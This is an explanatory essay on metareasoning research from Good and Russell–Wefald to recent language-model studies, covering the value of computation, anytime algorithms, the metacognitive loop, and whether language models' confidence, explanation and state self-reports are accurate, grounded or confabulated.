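# Metareasoning research before deep learning and the reliability of language model self-reports

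## What metareasoning is and what a self-report claims

Metareasoning is reasoning about a reasoning process. A program that plans a delivery route is reasoning. If it also works out whether another minute of planning is worth the delay, or why yesterday's plan failed, it is metareasoning. From the 1970s to the 2010s, AI researchers built programs that could do this, usually by giving the program a self-model. A self-model is anything a program stores or computes that represents its own abilities, states or procedures.

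Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce fluent statements about themselves, even though their developers did not write a self-model into them. A self-report is a statement of this kind, such as one about how sure the model is, why it gave an answer, what is happening inside it, or how it usually behaves. The builders of the older programs also faced the question of whether a machine's account of itself is correct and what makes it so, but with much simpler machinery. Their programs are an imperfect guide to language models because a builder could decide what a program recorded about itself, and nobody makes that decision for a language model in a similar way.

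### The three-level model

The usual model of metareasoning comes from Cox and Raja's *Metareasoning* (2008), a short manifesto that aimed to give a scattered field a common vocabulary. It divides an agent into three levels. At the ground level, the agent acts in an environment. At the object level, it takes in what happened, reasons about it and picks the next action. At the meta-level, it reasons about the object level. The meta-level relates to the object level roughly as the object level relates to the environment. It receives information about how the reasoning is going, which is called monitoring, and makes decisions about it, such as whether to carry on, stop or try another method, which is called control.

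When a student learns French vocabulary for a test, the word list, the pen and the test paper belong to the ground level. Memorising the words is object-level work. The thought "I know this one now" is monitoring, and moving on to the next word is control. Monitoring can fail while control works, and vice versa. A bored student may realise they haven't learned a word and skip it anyway. Another may follow the sensible rule of moving on once a word is learned, but wrongly judge that they have learned it.

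Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, also asked their readers to keep in mind the example of studying for an exam, and most of the model's structure comes from their work. They were psychologists writing about human memory, and they took the terms "object-level" and "meta-level" from the mathematician Hilbert and the philosopher Carnap. Their framework has three principles: mental processes split into levels, the meta-level contains a working model of the object level, and the direction in which information flows defines monitoring and control. They compared the two flows to the two ends of a telephone handset. Speaking into it tells you nothing about the person at the other end. Similarly, a system that only controls its own reasoning learns nothing from doing so, and needs monitoring as a separate component. The object level has no model of the meta-level. The 2008 manifesto does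 not cite this work. According to Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011), in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, Nelson and Narens proposed the scheme for people, Cox pointed out in 2005 that it also fits computer programs, and Cox and Raja extended it to the version with a ground level.

In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students studied each item for as long as they liked, after being told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything. They then recalled 49%. They apparently stopped when they felt they had learned the material, but that feeling was badly wrong. Each item had only one study session, so the result may not hold for people who revise repeatedly. Nelson and Narens suggested that such errors can arise because a judgement made straight after study may draw on short-term memory, while a test a week later will depend on long-term memory.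 Their preliminary results indicated that people judged their learning more accurately after a short delay.

The textbook example in computing is a planner that improves its plan step by step. It always has a best plan so far, and the meta-level has to decide whether to execute that plan or keep planning. Cox and Raja note that a program can make this choice without observing the outside world.

A system can reason about its own reasoning without a separate layer for doing so. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, contrast layered designs with the older systems Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, which use the same process to reason about a task and about their own reasoning. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator. When told to do better, the robot retrieves a memory of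 its own behaviour and applies its ordinary reasoning to it. It finds that it keeps closing the door only to open it again, and learns to leave the door open while items remain.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "metareasoning". In *Metareasoning*, the 2011 book they edited, Cox and Raja concede that there is no agreed definition. They quote the psychologist Ann Brown, who described research on metacognition as a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage". Metacognition is the broader term, covering memory and learning as well as reasoning. *Review of Metareasoning* raises the case of the chess computer Deep Thought, which searched some lines of play more deeply than others. Choosing which lines to deepen fits the three-level scheme exactly, but people don't generally call it metareasoning. Under the stricter test in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*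 (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025), a system is metacognitive if it uses a self-model in its dealings with itself. The self-model can be crude, even plain statistics of past behaviour. This test seems more useful for judging self-reports because it focuses on what the system can use to represent itself.

### Older work by date

Five lines of research overlapped in time.

- From 1952, decision-theoretic metareasoning. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who distinguished rationality that ignores the cost of thinking from rationality that counts it, and who in 1968 applied the idea to game-playing programs. Horvitz in 1987, and Dean and Boddy and then Russell and Wefald in 1988, developed it into methods for weighing the value of computation, which is the expected gain from one more piece of thinking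 minus its cost.
- From the mid-1970s, expert system explanation. Expert systems applied if-then rules that their builders had collected from human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, could answer a doctor who asked why it wanted some piece of information by displaying the rule it was trying to apply.
- From about 1980, reflective languages and logics. Weyhrauch's FOL (1980) was a logic system that could reason about its own proofs, and Smith's 3-Lisp (1982) was a programming language that let a running program inspect and alter its own execution. Genesereth (1983), in *An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture*, proposed a language for stating, in declarations, part of how a program should behave.
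- From the 1980s, cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a whole mind. Soar and PRODIGY, two early examples, both date from this decade. In 1995 John McCarthy argued that a robot should keep a journal of intellectual as well as physical events, so that it could consult its past beliefs. Nolte and colleagues found 36 architectures that keep some such record of their own processing.
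- From the 1990s, failure-explaining programs. Cox and Ram (1999) described Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that kept a trace of its reasoning and searched it for the cause of its mistakes. A later design, the metacognitive loop of Anderson and Perlis (2005), attached a monitor to another system to note anomalies, assess them and guide a response.

Cox and Raja judged that researchers had studied monitoring less well than control. This limits what the research can teach us about self-reports, because reporting on one's own reasoning first requires monitoring it.

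### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The numbers pass through many layers, often dozens. Each layer recomputes the numbers for a token, using those of the tokens before it. These temporary numbers, called activations, are the closest thing the model has to an internal state. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

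What each layer computes depends on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Training first adjusts them so that the model predicts large amounts of mostly human writing well. In post-training, developers use selected examples and rewards to shape how the model answers, including how it describes itself. Many current models also generate a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer, and each token of it becomes input for computing every later token.

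The model produces statements about itself by the same procedure as statements about anything else. It generates "I am fairly sure" token by token, just as it generates "Paris is in France." The cause might be a pattern in the activations that tracks uncertainty, the text already in the conversation, or post-training that made the phrase likely, and a reader can't tell which from the wording.

The procedure also contains no separate meta-level. If a language model does any metareasoning, it uses the same layers that do the reasoning, which makes it closer to Soar than to the three-storey picture. Laird and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is limited because a language model's activations are not labelled the way the contents of Soar's working memory are. Soar's working memory holds symbols that a programmer can read. When the program gets stuck, these include a structure that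 describes why.

### Four kinds of self-report

A self-report can make four quite different claims, and a different fact settles each.

| Kind of report | Typical wording | The fact that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence report | "I am likely to be right" | How often the system is right when it expresses that much confidence |
| Explanation | "I answered this way because..." | Which inputs and steps produced the answer |
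| State report | "This is my internal state now" | What the activations represent at that moment |
| Disposition report | "I tend to do this" | What the system does over many occasions |

Confidence reports are the easiest to check. With the answers, the stated confidence and an answer key, a researcher can measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Disposition reports take more work because the researcher has to run the system many times and count how often it behaves as reported, but they can still be checked from behaviour alone. Explanations are harder to check because they can fit every observable answer and still misdescribe how the system produced them, so the researcher has to trace the computation, or change something and watch the effect. Reports about a momentary internal state are also harder because the transcript may hold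 no evidence of that state.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others, and human memory gives some reason for caution. Nelson and Narens distinguish judgements of how easy something will be to learn, judgements of how well one has learned it, and the feeling of knowing something that one cannot currently recall. These three do not correlate highly, which led Nelson and Narens to think that each may draw on somewhat different aspects of memory.

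The older programs could also give only some kinds of self-report. Cox and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that neither Meta-AQUA nor the metacognitive loop had a sense of confidence while working on a task or could answer a question about which kinds of task it was good at. In the table's terms, Meta-AQUA could produce an explanation of a failure but not a confidence report or a disposition report.

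Results for language models are similarly mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models had some ability to estimate their own knowledge and predict their own behaviour, and others in which they misdescribed how they did a calculation. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews calibration, introspection on internal states and awareness of one's own behaviour as separate bodies of findings. It also criticises the use of "metacognition" for almost any procedure in which a model revises its output. A general claim that models do or do not "know themselves" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of report the researchers tested.

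### Accuracy, grounding, privileged access and confabulation

A report is accurate if it matches the fact about the system that it describes. It is grounded if it depends causally on that fact, so that changing the fact would change the report. Both definitions follow Lindsey, who gives an example of a report that meets one criterion but not the other.

A chatbot asked what it is may well answer that it is a transformer-based language model. This is usually accurate, because the transformer is the network design behind most current language models. But the model gives this answer because training made it likely, not because it examined its own architecture. A network of a different design trained on the same data would presumably give the same answer, which would then be false. The report is therefore ungrounded even when it is correct, because it does not depend on the architecture it describes.

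Denials of introspection should be treated the same way. Nolte and colleagues open their review with an exchange in which ChatGPT denies introspecting "in the way humans do". Whether or not that answer is true, post-training can teach a model to deny introspection as easily as to claim it.

A report can also be grounded but inaccurate. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is inaccurate, but its reading is grounded because it depends on the weight of the person standing on it. Such a report is often still useful, because a user who knows the error can correct for it. An ungrounded report cannot be corrected this way. It stays accurate as long as the conditions assumed in training hold, and nothing in the report shows when they no longer do.

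Privileged access is a stronger claim than grounding. A system has it when it can know something about itself that an observer with the same inputs and outputs could not know as well. Suppose a flatmate tests the student on the vocabulary every evening and then predicts Friday's score. If the flatmate predicts as well as the student, the student's self-knowledge may be real, but it is not privileged on this question. Language models can easily gain unprivileged self-knowledge, because their earlier output is part of their input. Lindsey gives the example of a model that detects, from its own odd replies, that a user has manipulated it into breaking its rules. The model's report is accurate and depends on its real state through those replies, but anyone reading the conversation could have reached the same conclusion.

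Lindsey excludes such cases by requiring internality, which means that the state's influence on the report must not pass through the model's own output. Internality is close to privileged access but distinct from it, because privileged access concerns whether the system ends up better informed than an outsider. A model could read its activations by a purely internal route and still do no better than a competent observer who had only the transcript.

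A confabulation is a plausible account of oneself that did not come from access to the thing it describes. The term comes from the study of human patients, and it does not imply lying or even error, since a confabulated account can happen to be true. Language models can easily confabulate because their training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. As Lindsey points out, this text gives models a pattern for sounding introspective whether or not they introspect. Lindsey concludes that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation, so the paper's experiments use concept injection, which adds a known pattern to the model's activations to see whether the model reports it.

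Self-reports can still be useful evidence despite these problems. Nelson and Narens had the same worry about people's introspection, which they compared to a telescope. An early astronomer might take the view through a telescope as correct, while a specialist in optics studies the instrument to learn which parts of the image come from the sky and which from the lens. Nelson and Narens took the specialist's approach, treating their subjects' reports as behaviour that a theory of memory has to explain, distortions included. They also argued that flawed introspection is worth studying because a system may use it to decide what to do next, as the students did when they closed the book at 49%.

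## Forecasting the value of further thinking

A program with a usable plan needs a way to decide whether to improve the plan or act on it. I. J. Good proposed including the time and effort of thinking in the decision, an approach he called Type II rationality.

In the late 1980s, Horvitz and colleagues turned the idea into a quantity that a program could estimate while it worked, and applied it to a case from intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody puts her on a ventilator, she may go into cardiac arrest. If she isn't, putting her on one creates a serious risk of pneumonia, and doctors may need a long time to wean her off it. A program can calculate the probability of respiratory failure from a network of 37 linked medical variables, but the calculation is slow, and delay is dangerous if she does need treatment. So the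 program has to decide whether to recommend the ventilator, and whether to keep calculating before it recommends anything.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald gave this approach its standard form in 1991, under the name rational metareasoning. An agent should choose its computations the way it chooses its actions, by what it expects to gain from them. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation like this:

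VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ U(a | b′) − maxₐ U(a | b) ] − cost(c)

- c is the computation under consideration.
- b is the program's current belief state, meaning everything it now estimates about its options.
- b′ is the belief state it will have after c, which it cannot know in advance.
- U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a, or how good a would be on average if the beliefs b are right. The term maxₐ picks out the best action.
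- E is an average over the possible b′, each weighted by its probability.
- cost(c) is the price of the computation, usually in time, converted into the same units as utility.

The program runs whichever computation has the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops and acts.

Suppose a program values action A at 10 and action B at 8. A computation would reveal B's true value but subtract 0.3 from the program's payoff. B is worth 14 with probability 0.2 and 6.5 otherwise, which averages to 8, the program's present estimate. If B turns out to be worth 14, the program switches to B and gains 4 over A. Otherwise it takes A, as it would have anyway, and gains nothing. The value of the computation is therefore 0.2 × 4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the program should run it.

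Now suppose the true probability is 0.05. The value becomes 0.05 × 4 − 0.3 = −0.1. The program's arithmetic was correct, but it wastes effort because its self-model is wrong. The figure of 0.2 is partly a belief about B, but the program uses it as a forecast about its own next computation, and this forecast was too optimistic.

The forecast doesn't need to be very precise. The computation breaks even at a probability of 0.075, so a program that estimated 0.1 or 0.4 would make the same choice as one that estimated 0.2. Pessimistic errors are harder to correct, though. A program that wrongly estimates the probability at 0.05 will skip a computation worth 0.5, and so never collect the results that would correct the estimate.

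Under the formula, information also has value only if it could change the choice. If B could be worth at most 9.5, learning its exact value would be useless, since A would still be the better choice. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a set of notes on Russell and Wefald's work, lists this as one of two cases in which computing is pointless. The other is when the improvement is too small to justify the time.

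### Performance profiles and anytime algorithms

The builders of these programs got the probabilities in the formula largely by timing the programs. This approach works best with an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment with a usable answer and gives better answers the longer it runs. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) lists four desirable properties for such an algorithm: any amount of time yields some value, the value never falls as the time increases, a small cut in time never causes a sudden large loss, and the algorithm eventually reaches an ideal answer. A performance profile plots the quality of the answer against the time spent. Builders usually pooled the figures from many problems, although a more careful system could adjust the curve to features of the problem at hand.

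Horvitz and colleagues measured how quickly the intensive-care calculation converged. The program kept an upper and a lower bound on the probability of respiratory failure. In a typical run, on a computer with a 17 MHz processor, the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. From this rate the program could estimate what another minute would add. In sample cases the evidence crossed the threshold for a treatment decision well before the calculation finished. Horvitz and colleagues also suggested that a program could use its idle time to invent plausible cases, run itself on them and store the results.

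Horvitz and Breese worked out the stopping time for a curve of this kind. Suppose the quality of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), where k sets how fast the answer improves, and each second of delay reduces the answer's value by c. The program should stop when the gain from another second equals the loss from delay, which happens at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, it should stop after 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If c doubles, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value drops to 0.02.

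The program's self-model in this example consists only of the number k. If its estimate of k is 0.1 but the true value is 0.05, the same formulas make it stop at 9.16 seconds and predict a net value of 0.23, when the actual net value is almost exactly zero. With the correct k, it would have stopped at about 4.5 seconds and correctly predicted a net value of 0.02.

An engineer with a stopwatch could have compiled the same curve without knowing how the algorithm worked, and anyone who had the curve could have forecast the program's progress as well as the program did. The program's self-knowledge was often accurate, but it involved no introspection and was not privileged. It was also weakly grounded. If someone moved the program to a faster computer, the stored figure of 36 seconds would stay the same until somebody measured again.

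This bears on language models, although the builders of these programs were not writing about self-reports and did not draw these inferences themselves. If a model correctly predicts how well it will do on a task, that doesn't show introspection, because a table of past results would support the same prediction. Without such a table, or something in its training that plays the same role, a model has no obvious basis for saying how long a problem will take it.

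### Looking one step ahead

Russell and Wefald's full definition includes the benefit of a computation and of everything the program might sensibly compute afterwards. That is too much to calculate, so they and most of their successors assumed that the next computation would be the last. The formula above relies on this assumption.

The assumption fails when thinking improves the decision only after several steps. The computation in the earlier example could be split into two halves, each with a penalty of 0.15, where the first half alone reveals nothing. The two halves together would still be worth 0.5, but a program that looks one step ahead calculates a penalty of 0.15 and no benefit, so it never starts.

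A subtler failure is to think but start with the wrong step, since the best first step depends on how many steps will follow. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a robot at the edge of a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because no other test can settle the matter alone. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening. That plan is worth 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 for any plan that begins with another test.

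Conitzer and Sandholm proved that planning such a sequence of tests is PSPACE-hard in general. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are even harder than NP-complete ones, and nobody has a method for either that is sure to stay fast as the problem grows. A program therefore can't simply drop the one-step assumption and calculate the right answer.

A program may be able to learn a good approximation of the value of further thinking. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) observed that the benefit of further thinking usually lies between the benefit of one more computation and the benefit of knowing everything, which are both easier to compute. They estimated the true value as a weighted mixture of figures like these, minus a penalty for computing, and let the program find the weights by trial and error on practice problems.

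They tested this on small problems where they could compute the perfect policy for comparison. In choosing between several uncertain options, the learned policy reached 99.1% of the best possible score, or 0.65 against 0.66. The one-step rule scored 0.60, and a policy of always thinking as much as possible scored 0.20. On a problem about when to stop, the learned policy beat the one-step rule by 20% on average. But as the penalty for each computation rose, the mixture that best matched the true value shifted until it consisted of the one-step figure alone. This makes sense, because when only one more computation is worthwhile, a program loses nothing by planning for one.

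The result depends on the strong assumption that the program has an exact model of its own computational machinery. Callaway and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. The model specifies what each computation could reveal and with what probability. The program learns only how to use this model, and the experiments do not test what happens when the model is wrong.

### One computation at a time

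A program that scores each computation separately can also go wrong when several problems share the same limited time. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company that has to plan delivery routes in three cities before morning. More computing time on a city's routes saves more money there, and the company knows each city's exact performance profile. With five hours available, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5 units. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, saving 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because computing the third city's routes saves little until it has run for a long time.

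Even with perfect forecasts, this allocation problem is NP-complete. It is related to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The best division of time is quick to compute if each extra hour on a problem brings less improvement than the hour before. Real algorithms often break that condition, because they have a setup phase that produces nothing, or because they get stuck and then improve again after switching to another search method.

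Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness results concern the worst case, so methods that are approximate or usually fast are still possible. The two researchers did not mean the results as an argument against metareasoning. The results do show that a program with a perfect model of itself would not automatically know what to think about next.

### Treating metareasoning as free

The formula accounts for the time spent on computation c but not the time spent deciding whether c is worthwhile. Horvitz and Breese divided the total time into three parts: carrying out the solution, planning how to solve the problem, and deciding how to split time between those two. More planning makes the solution run faster but leaves less time to run it. When simple curves describe this trade-off, a short formula gives the best split, and working it out takes a small, constant amount of time.

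That constant prevents a regress. If deciding how to think takes time, a program ought to decide how long to spend deciding, and so on. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, showed that the regress is a practical problem for planners. Finding the optimal times to plan takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem, and may require solving it completely first, which defeats the purpose of limiting planning time.

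The time spent on metareasoning matters less when each reasoning step is long. Callaway and colleagues imagined an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, using weather simulations that each take between 15 minutes and a day. Their method took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose the next simulation. Even under a much more cautious estimate, metareasoning took no more time than one simulation, and it led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly. For a language model, the smallest step is a single token. A separate calculation before each token would probably use more computation than it saved, which is a good reason to build the decision about whether to continue into the model through training.

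### An experiment on the metareasoning gap

Lin and colleagues studied when metareasoning is worth using. Their simulated agent had to cross a 100 by 100 grid to a goal in the top right corner, and at each step it could either move or think. In the basic version, it moved 11 cells at a time while the wind pushed it by 10, so a move straight into the wind gained one cell. Its initial policy was based only on distance to the goal and ignored the wind. This was a poor starting point because the agent began directly below the goal, in the only column where the wind blew downward.

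The planner improved its policy by simulating journeys. For each possible move it kept an upper bound on the total cost of reaching the goal, which fell as planning continued, and it ranked the move with the lowest bound first. Lin and colleagues used a simple forecast of the next drop. They assumed that another round of planning would lower each bound by some amount between zero and the last drop, with every amount equally likely. From this the program estimated the chance that another move would overtake the top-ranked one, and how much that would save. It ran another round of planning if the estimated saving was greater than the cost of the round, and did so by default if it had no previous drop to use.

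Unlike a stored performance profile, this self-model used the planner's progress in the present run, and it needed no training data. It still extrapolated from measured results and contained no information about why the bounds were falling.

Lin and colleagues compared the method with three simpler rules. One was to think for a fixed number of rounds at the start and then only act, another was to think with a fixed probability at every step, and the third was to think only when there was no record of earlier drops. They ran each method on 1,000 journeys under each set of conditions. To measure the possible improvement, they defined the metareasoning gap as the expected cost of the initial policy divided by the expected cost under ideal metareasoning. Nobody could compute the ideal cost, so they substituted the cost of the best possible plan if thinking added no cost, which gives an upper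 limit on the gap.

| Setting | Cost of initial policy | Cost of best plan | Upper limit on the gap | Result for the metareasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, price of thinking varied | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 | Beat even the best-tuned simple rule |
| Wind, price of acting varied | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 | Beat even the best-tuned simple rule |
| Very expensive starting cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 | Did well by leaving the start quickly |
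| Agent drifts while thinking, few ways back | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 | No large gain |
| Agent drifts while thinking, more ways back | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 | Much better than with few ways back |

The simple rules could also do well, but only with the right number of rounds or the right probability, and the right setting changed from one condition to the next. The metareasoner needed no tuning, and it also beat the rule of thinking only where records were missing, so the forecast itself helped. A version that treated the drops for different moves as unrelated did worse because it overestimated the uncertainty and therefore the value of thinking.

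The agent's failure when there were few ways back is the most informative result. The wind carried the agent off while it thought, usually away from the goal, and into a cell it had never visited. Because it had no record of earlier drops there, it thought by default and drifted into another unfamiliar cell. The self-model had no data in the places where thinking did the most harm, and defaulting to thinking made the problem worse. Many runs went well, but the bad ones made the average result worse, and a rule of thinking for one to three rounds at the start was close to optimal.

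The table also gives some reason to doubt the metareasoning gap as a measure. Lin and colleagues conclude that their methods excel when the gap is large, yet the method did better at a gap of 1.8 than at 3.8. They acknowledge that the gap at the starting cell can mislead, because it may be much larger elsewhere on the grid. The agent also can't use the measure, since computing it requires knowing the best plan.

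Dropping the one-step assumption and forecasting several rounds of thinking ahead made performance worse, because each forecast relied on the one before and the errors accumulated. With such a rough self-model, looking one step ahead and checking again at every step worked better.

### Teaching language models to ration their reasoning

Language models revived the question of when further thinking is worthwhile, because every token in a chain of thought takes time and money. De Sabbata and colleagues trained three small models, Phi-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with a reward modelled on the value of computation. The reward was the amount by which a chain of thought raised the (log) probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty that grew with the logarithm of the chain's length. For each question, the model wrote four chains, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward among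 those that reached the correct answer. They then trained the model on these chains and repeated the process.

The trained models generated 20 to 37% fewer tokens than the comparison methods, with about the same accuracy on questions in science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They also adapted the length of their responses to the difficulty of the question. Mistral-7B used 125 tokens on hard questions and 32 on easy ones. When trained with a similar method that rewarded only correct answers, it used 149 and 98. A question counted as easy if Phi-2 could answer it without any chain of thought, which is a rough measure of difficulty for the other two models.

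The reward depends on the correct answer, which the researchers had during training but a model in use does not have. Training leaves the model with a habit of writing less on some kinds of question, which should not be read as a calculation of the value of its own thinking. The habit may rest on an internal estimate of difficulty, but the experiment doesn't show one, and it gives no reason to think the model could report such an estimate if asked.

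Later training methods have achieved similar reductions in length. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 40% shorter after training with SAGE-GRPO, while its accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.8%. Four competing methods shortened the answers about as much but lowered accuracy by between one and three percentage points. Much of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary, but these results don't show whether the model could tell that before the training.

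All of these methods treat one question at a time, so they don't address the newspaper company's problem. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for each exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth, and could skip questions or take them in any order.

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared on the page, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two orders. The correlation between a question's points and the effort it received was never above 0.11 on average. As the exams got longer, the models neglected more of the later questions. The five open-weight models did substantial work on 80% of a 5-question exam but only 40% of a 20-question one. In one set of 10-question exams, about a third of all reasoning tokens went to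 questions that the same model had failed even with a generous budget for that question alone.

Fan and colleagues compared the models' choices with a list of the questions that offered the most points per token, and found that the two overlapped no more than they would by chance. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, two versions of DeepSeek-V4 still answered largely in the order given, and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. Telling the models to plan their budget made them spread their effort over more questions but didn't improve their choice of questions.

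On the 20-question exams, every model scored lower than it did when the researchers gave each question an equal share of the budget. Equal shares require no forecast, so the mathematical difficulty of the allocation problem doesn't explain the low scores. On 5-question exams, the models did slightly better than they did with equal shares. The study did not include the strongest closed models, so it may understate what current systems can do.

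These exams mix planning with solving, and a model might plan well but lose track of the plan. *TRIAGE* (Nazi and Dipta, 2026) separates the two by requiring a model to commit to a plan for a whole set of tasks before attempting any of them. The score depends on how the plan turns out. The model doesn't report how confident it feels, which is a separate question from whether it can allocate effort well.

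Oh and Gobet (2025) argue in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that language models lack a monitoring stage. Common designs generate an answer and then check it, without first assessing the task or choosing a strategy. They cite a finding that models which commit to a poor opening lose nearly 20% in accuracy and rarely recover. They propose adding a stage that estimates difficulty before reasoning begins, an idea they take from the psychologist Flavell's 1979 model of human metacognition. They have not tested this framework.

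*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) provides some evidence for making the decision explicit. Its agent has a separate process for deciding what work to do next, including how to build on earlier results. With three frontier models on four benchmarks, this agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and often kept improving with more computation where direct control levelled off. Its judgments of its finished work were also more reliable than the worker processes' confidence. The models could evidently use extra computation well when a separate process directed it, which suggests that part of the trouble in Fan and colleagues' exams was with control rather than the ability to solve the questions.

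## Confidence reports and whether they guide behaviour

A confidence report, such as "I am likely to be right," assesses an answer, whereas a forecast of the value of further reasoning assesses work the program has not yet done. Two properties make a confidence report useful, and a system can have either one without the other.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, and discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose programs A and B each answer the same ten questions and get six right. A states 60% confidence in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. B states 95% confidence in its six right answers and 90% in its four wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, but its discrimination is perfect, so anyone who notices the pattern can pick out every mistake.

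Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip, and B scores 1. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A's error is 0 and B's is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39.

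B is easier to repair because it needs only a correction table that changes 95% to 100% and 90% to 0%. No table can repair A, because A reports 60% for every question. A could have copied that figure from a performance profile without reading the questions.

### The metacognitive loop

A system can also respond to signs of trouble without reporting any confidence. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis wanted programs to cope with changes their designers had not foreseen. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle that ran into a fence it could not detect and kept trying to drive forward. If it had expected to make progress, it could at least have noticed that it wasn't making any. Their remedy, the metacognitive loop, has three steps: note an anomaly, assess it, and guide a response into place.

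They illustrate the loop with the example of waiting at a restaurant for a friend who is due at noon. The program stores the expectation that it will see the friend at 12:00. At noon, it turns this expectation into a belief that the friend is there. Its senses give it the belief that the friend is not there, and a simple rule flags the contradiction. This completes the first step without a special theory of lateness.

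The program assesses the anomaly by comparing it with a stored list of anomaly types. It matches "missed appointment", which has a list of possible responses, and picks the first, a phone call. If no type matches, it uses a general response, such as asking for help, trial and error, or giving up. Guiding the response may mean changing a belief, calling another program or retraining a component. The loop then monitors whether the response works, and treats a repair that makes no progress for long enough as a new anomaly.

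In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) tested the idea on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their learner moved around an 8 by 8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. It kept a table of the expected reward for each move in each square, and moved at random 5% of the time to keep exploring. After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. In the most severe cases, a reward of 10 became a penalty of 10 and vice versa. They ran each of 22 such changes 20 times and measured performance as a share of the best possible average reward.

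The standard learner eventually adapts to any change, but it performed worse when the change was more severe (a correlation of −0.85). The researchers then added increasingly complex monitors, each of which acted only after three anomalies.

| Version | What it did after three anomalies | Average performance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Had no monitor | 0.530 |
| Simple monitor | Discarded the table and relearned everything | 0.545 |
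| Sensitive monitor | Did the same, but also counted long waits and falling average reward as anomalies | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | Raised random moves to 80% for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
| Decaying exploration | Raised random moves to 80%, then reduced them gradually | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated monitor | Judged how serious the anomalies were, then relearned or explored | 0.567 |

The best monitor improved average performance by a modest 7% or so, but the effect depended on how severe the change was. Relearning from scratch helped a lot after severe changes and did harm after mild ones, where the old table was still nearly right. The sensitive monitor triggered too easily and sometimes discarded three or four tables in a single run. According to Anderson and colleagues, monitoring improves performance when the number of real problems it catches, times the benefit of catching each, exceeds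 the number of false alarms times the harm from each. The averages also understate the benefit of steady exploration, which scored 0.70 over the last 2,000 moves, compared with 0.60 for the standard learner. A longer test might have ranked them differently.

The monitors could also miss changes in places the learner had learned to avoid. If the penalty in one corner became a reward, the learner seldom encountered the change, so the sophisticated monitor underestimated how much had changed and responded too mildly. Lin and colleagues' drifting agent failed for a similar reason.

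The learner's self-model consisted of a few running figures, such as the expected reward and the expected time between rewards. The learner produced no confidence reports. Its monitoring guided its behaviour because the programmers had connected each kind of violated expectation to a response.

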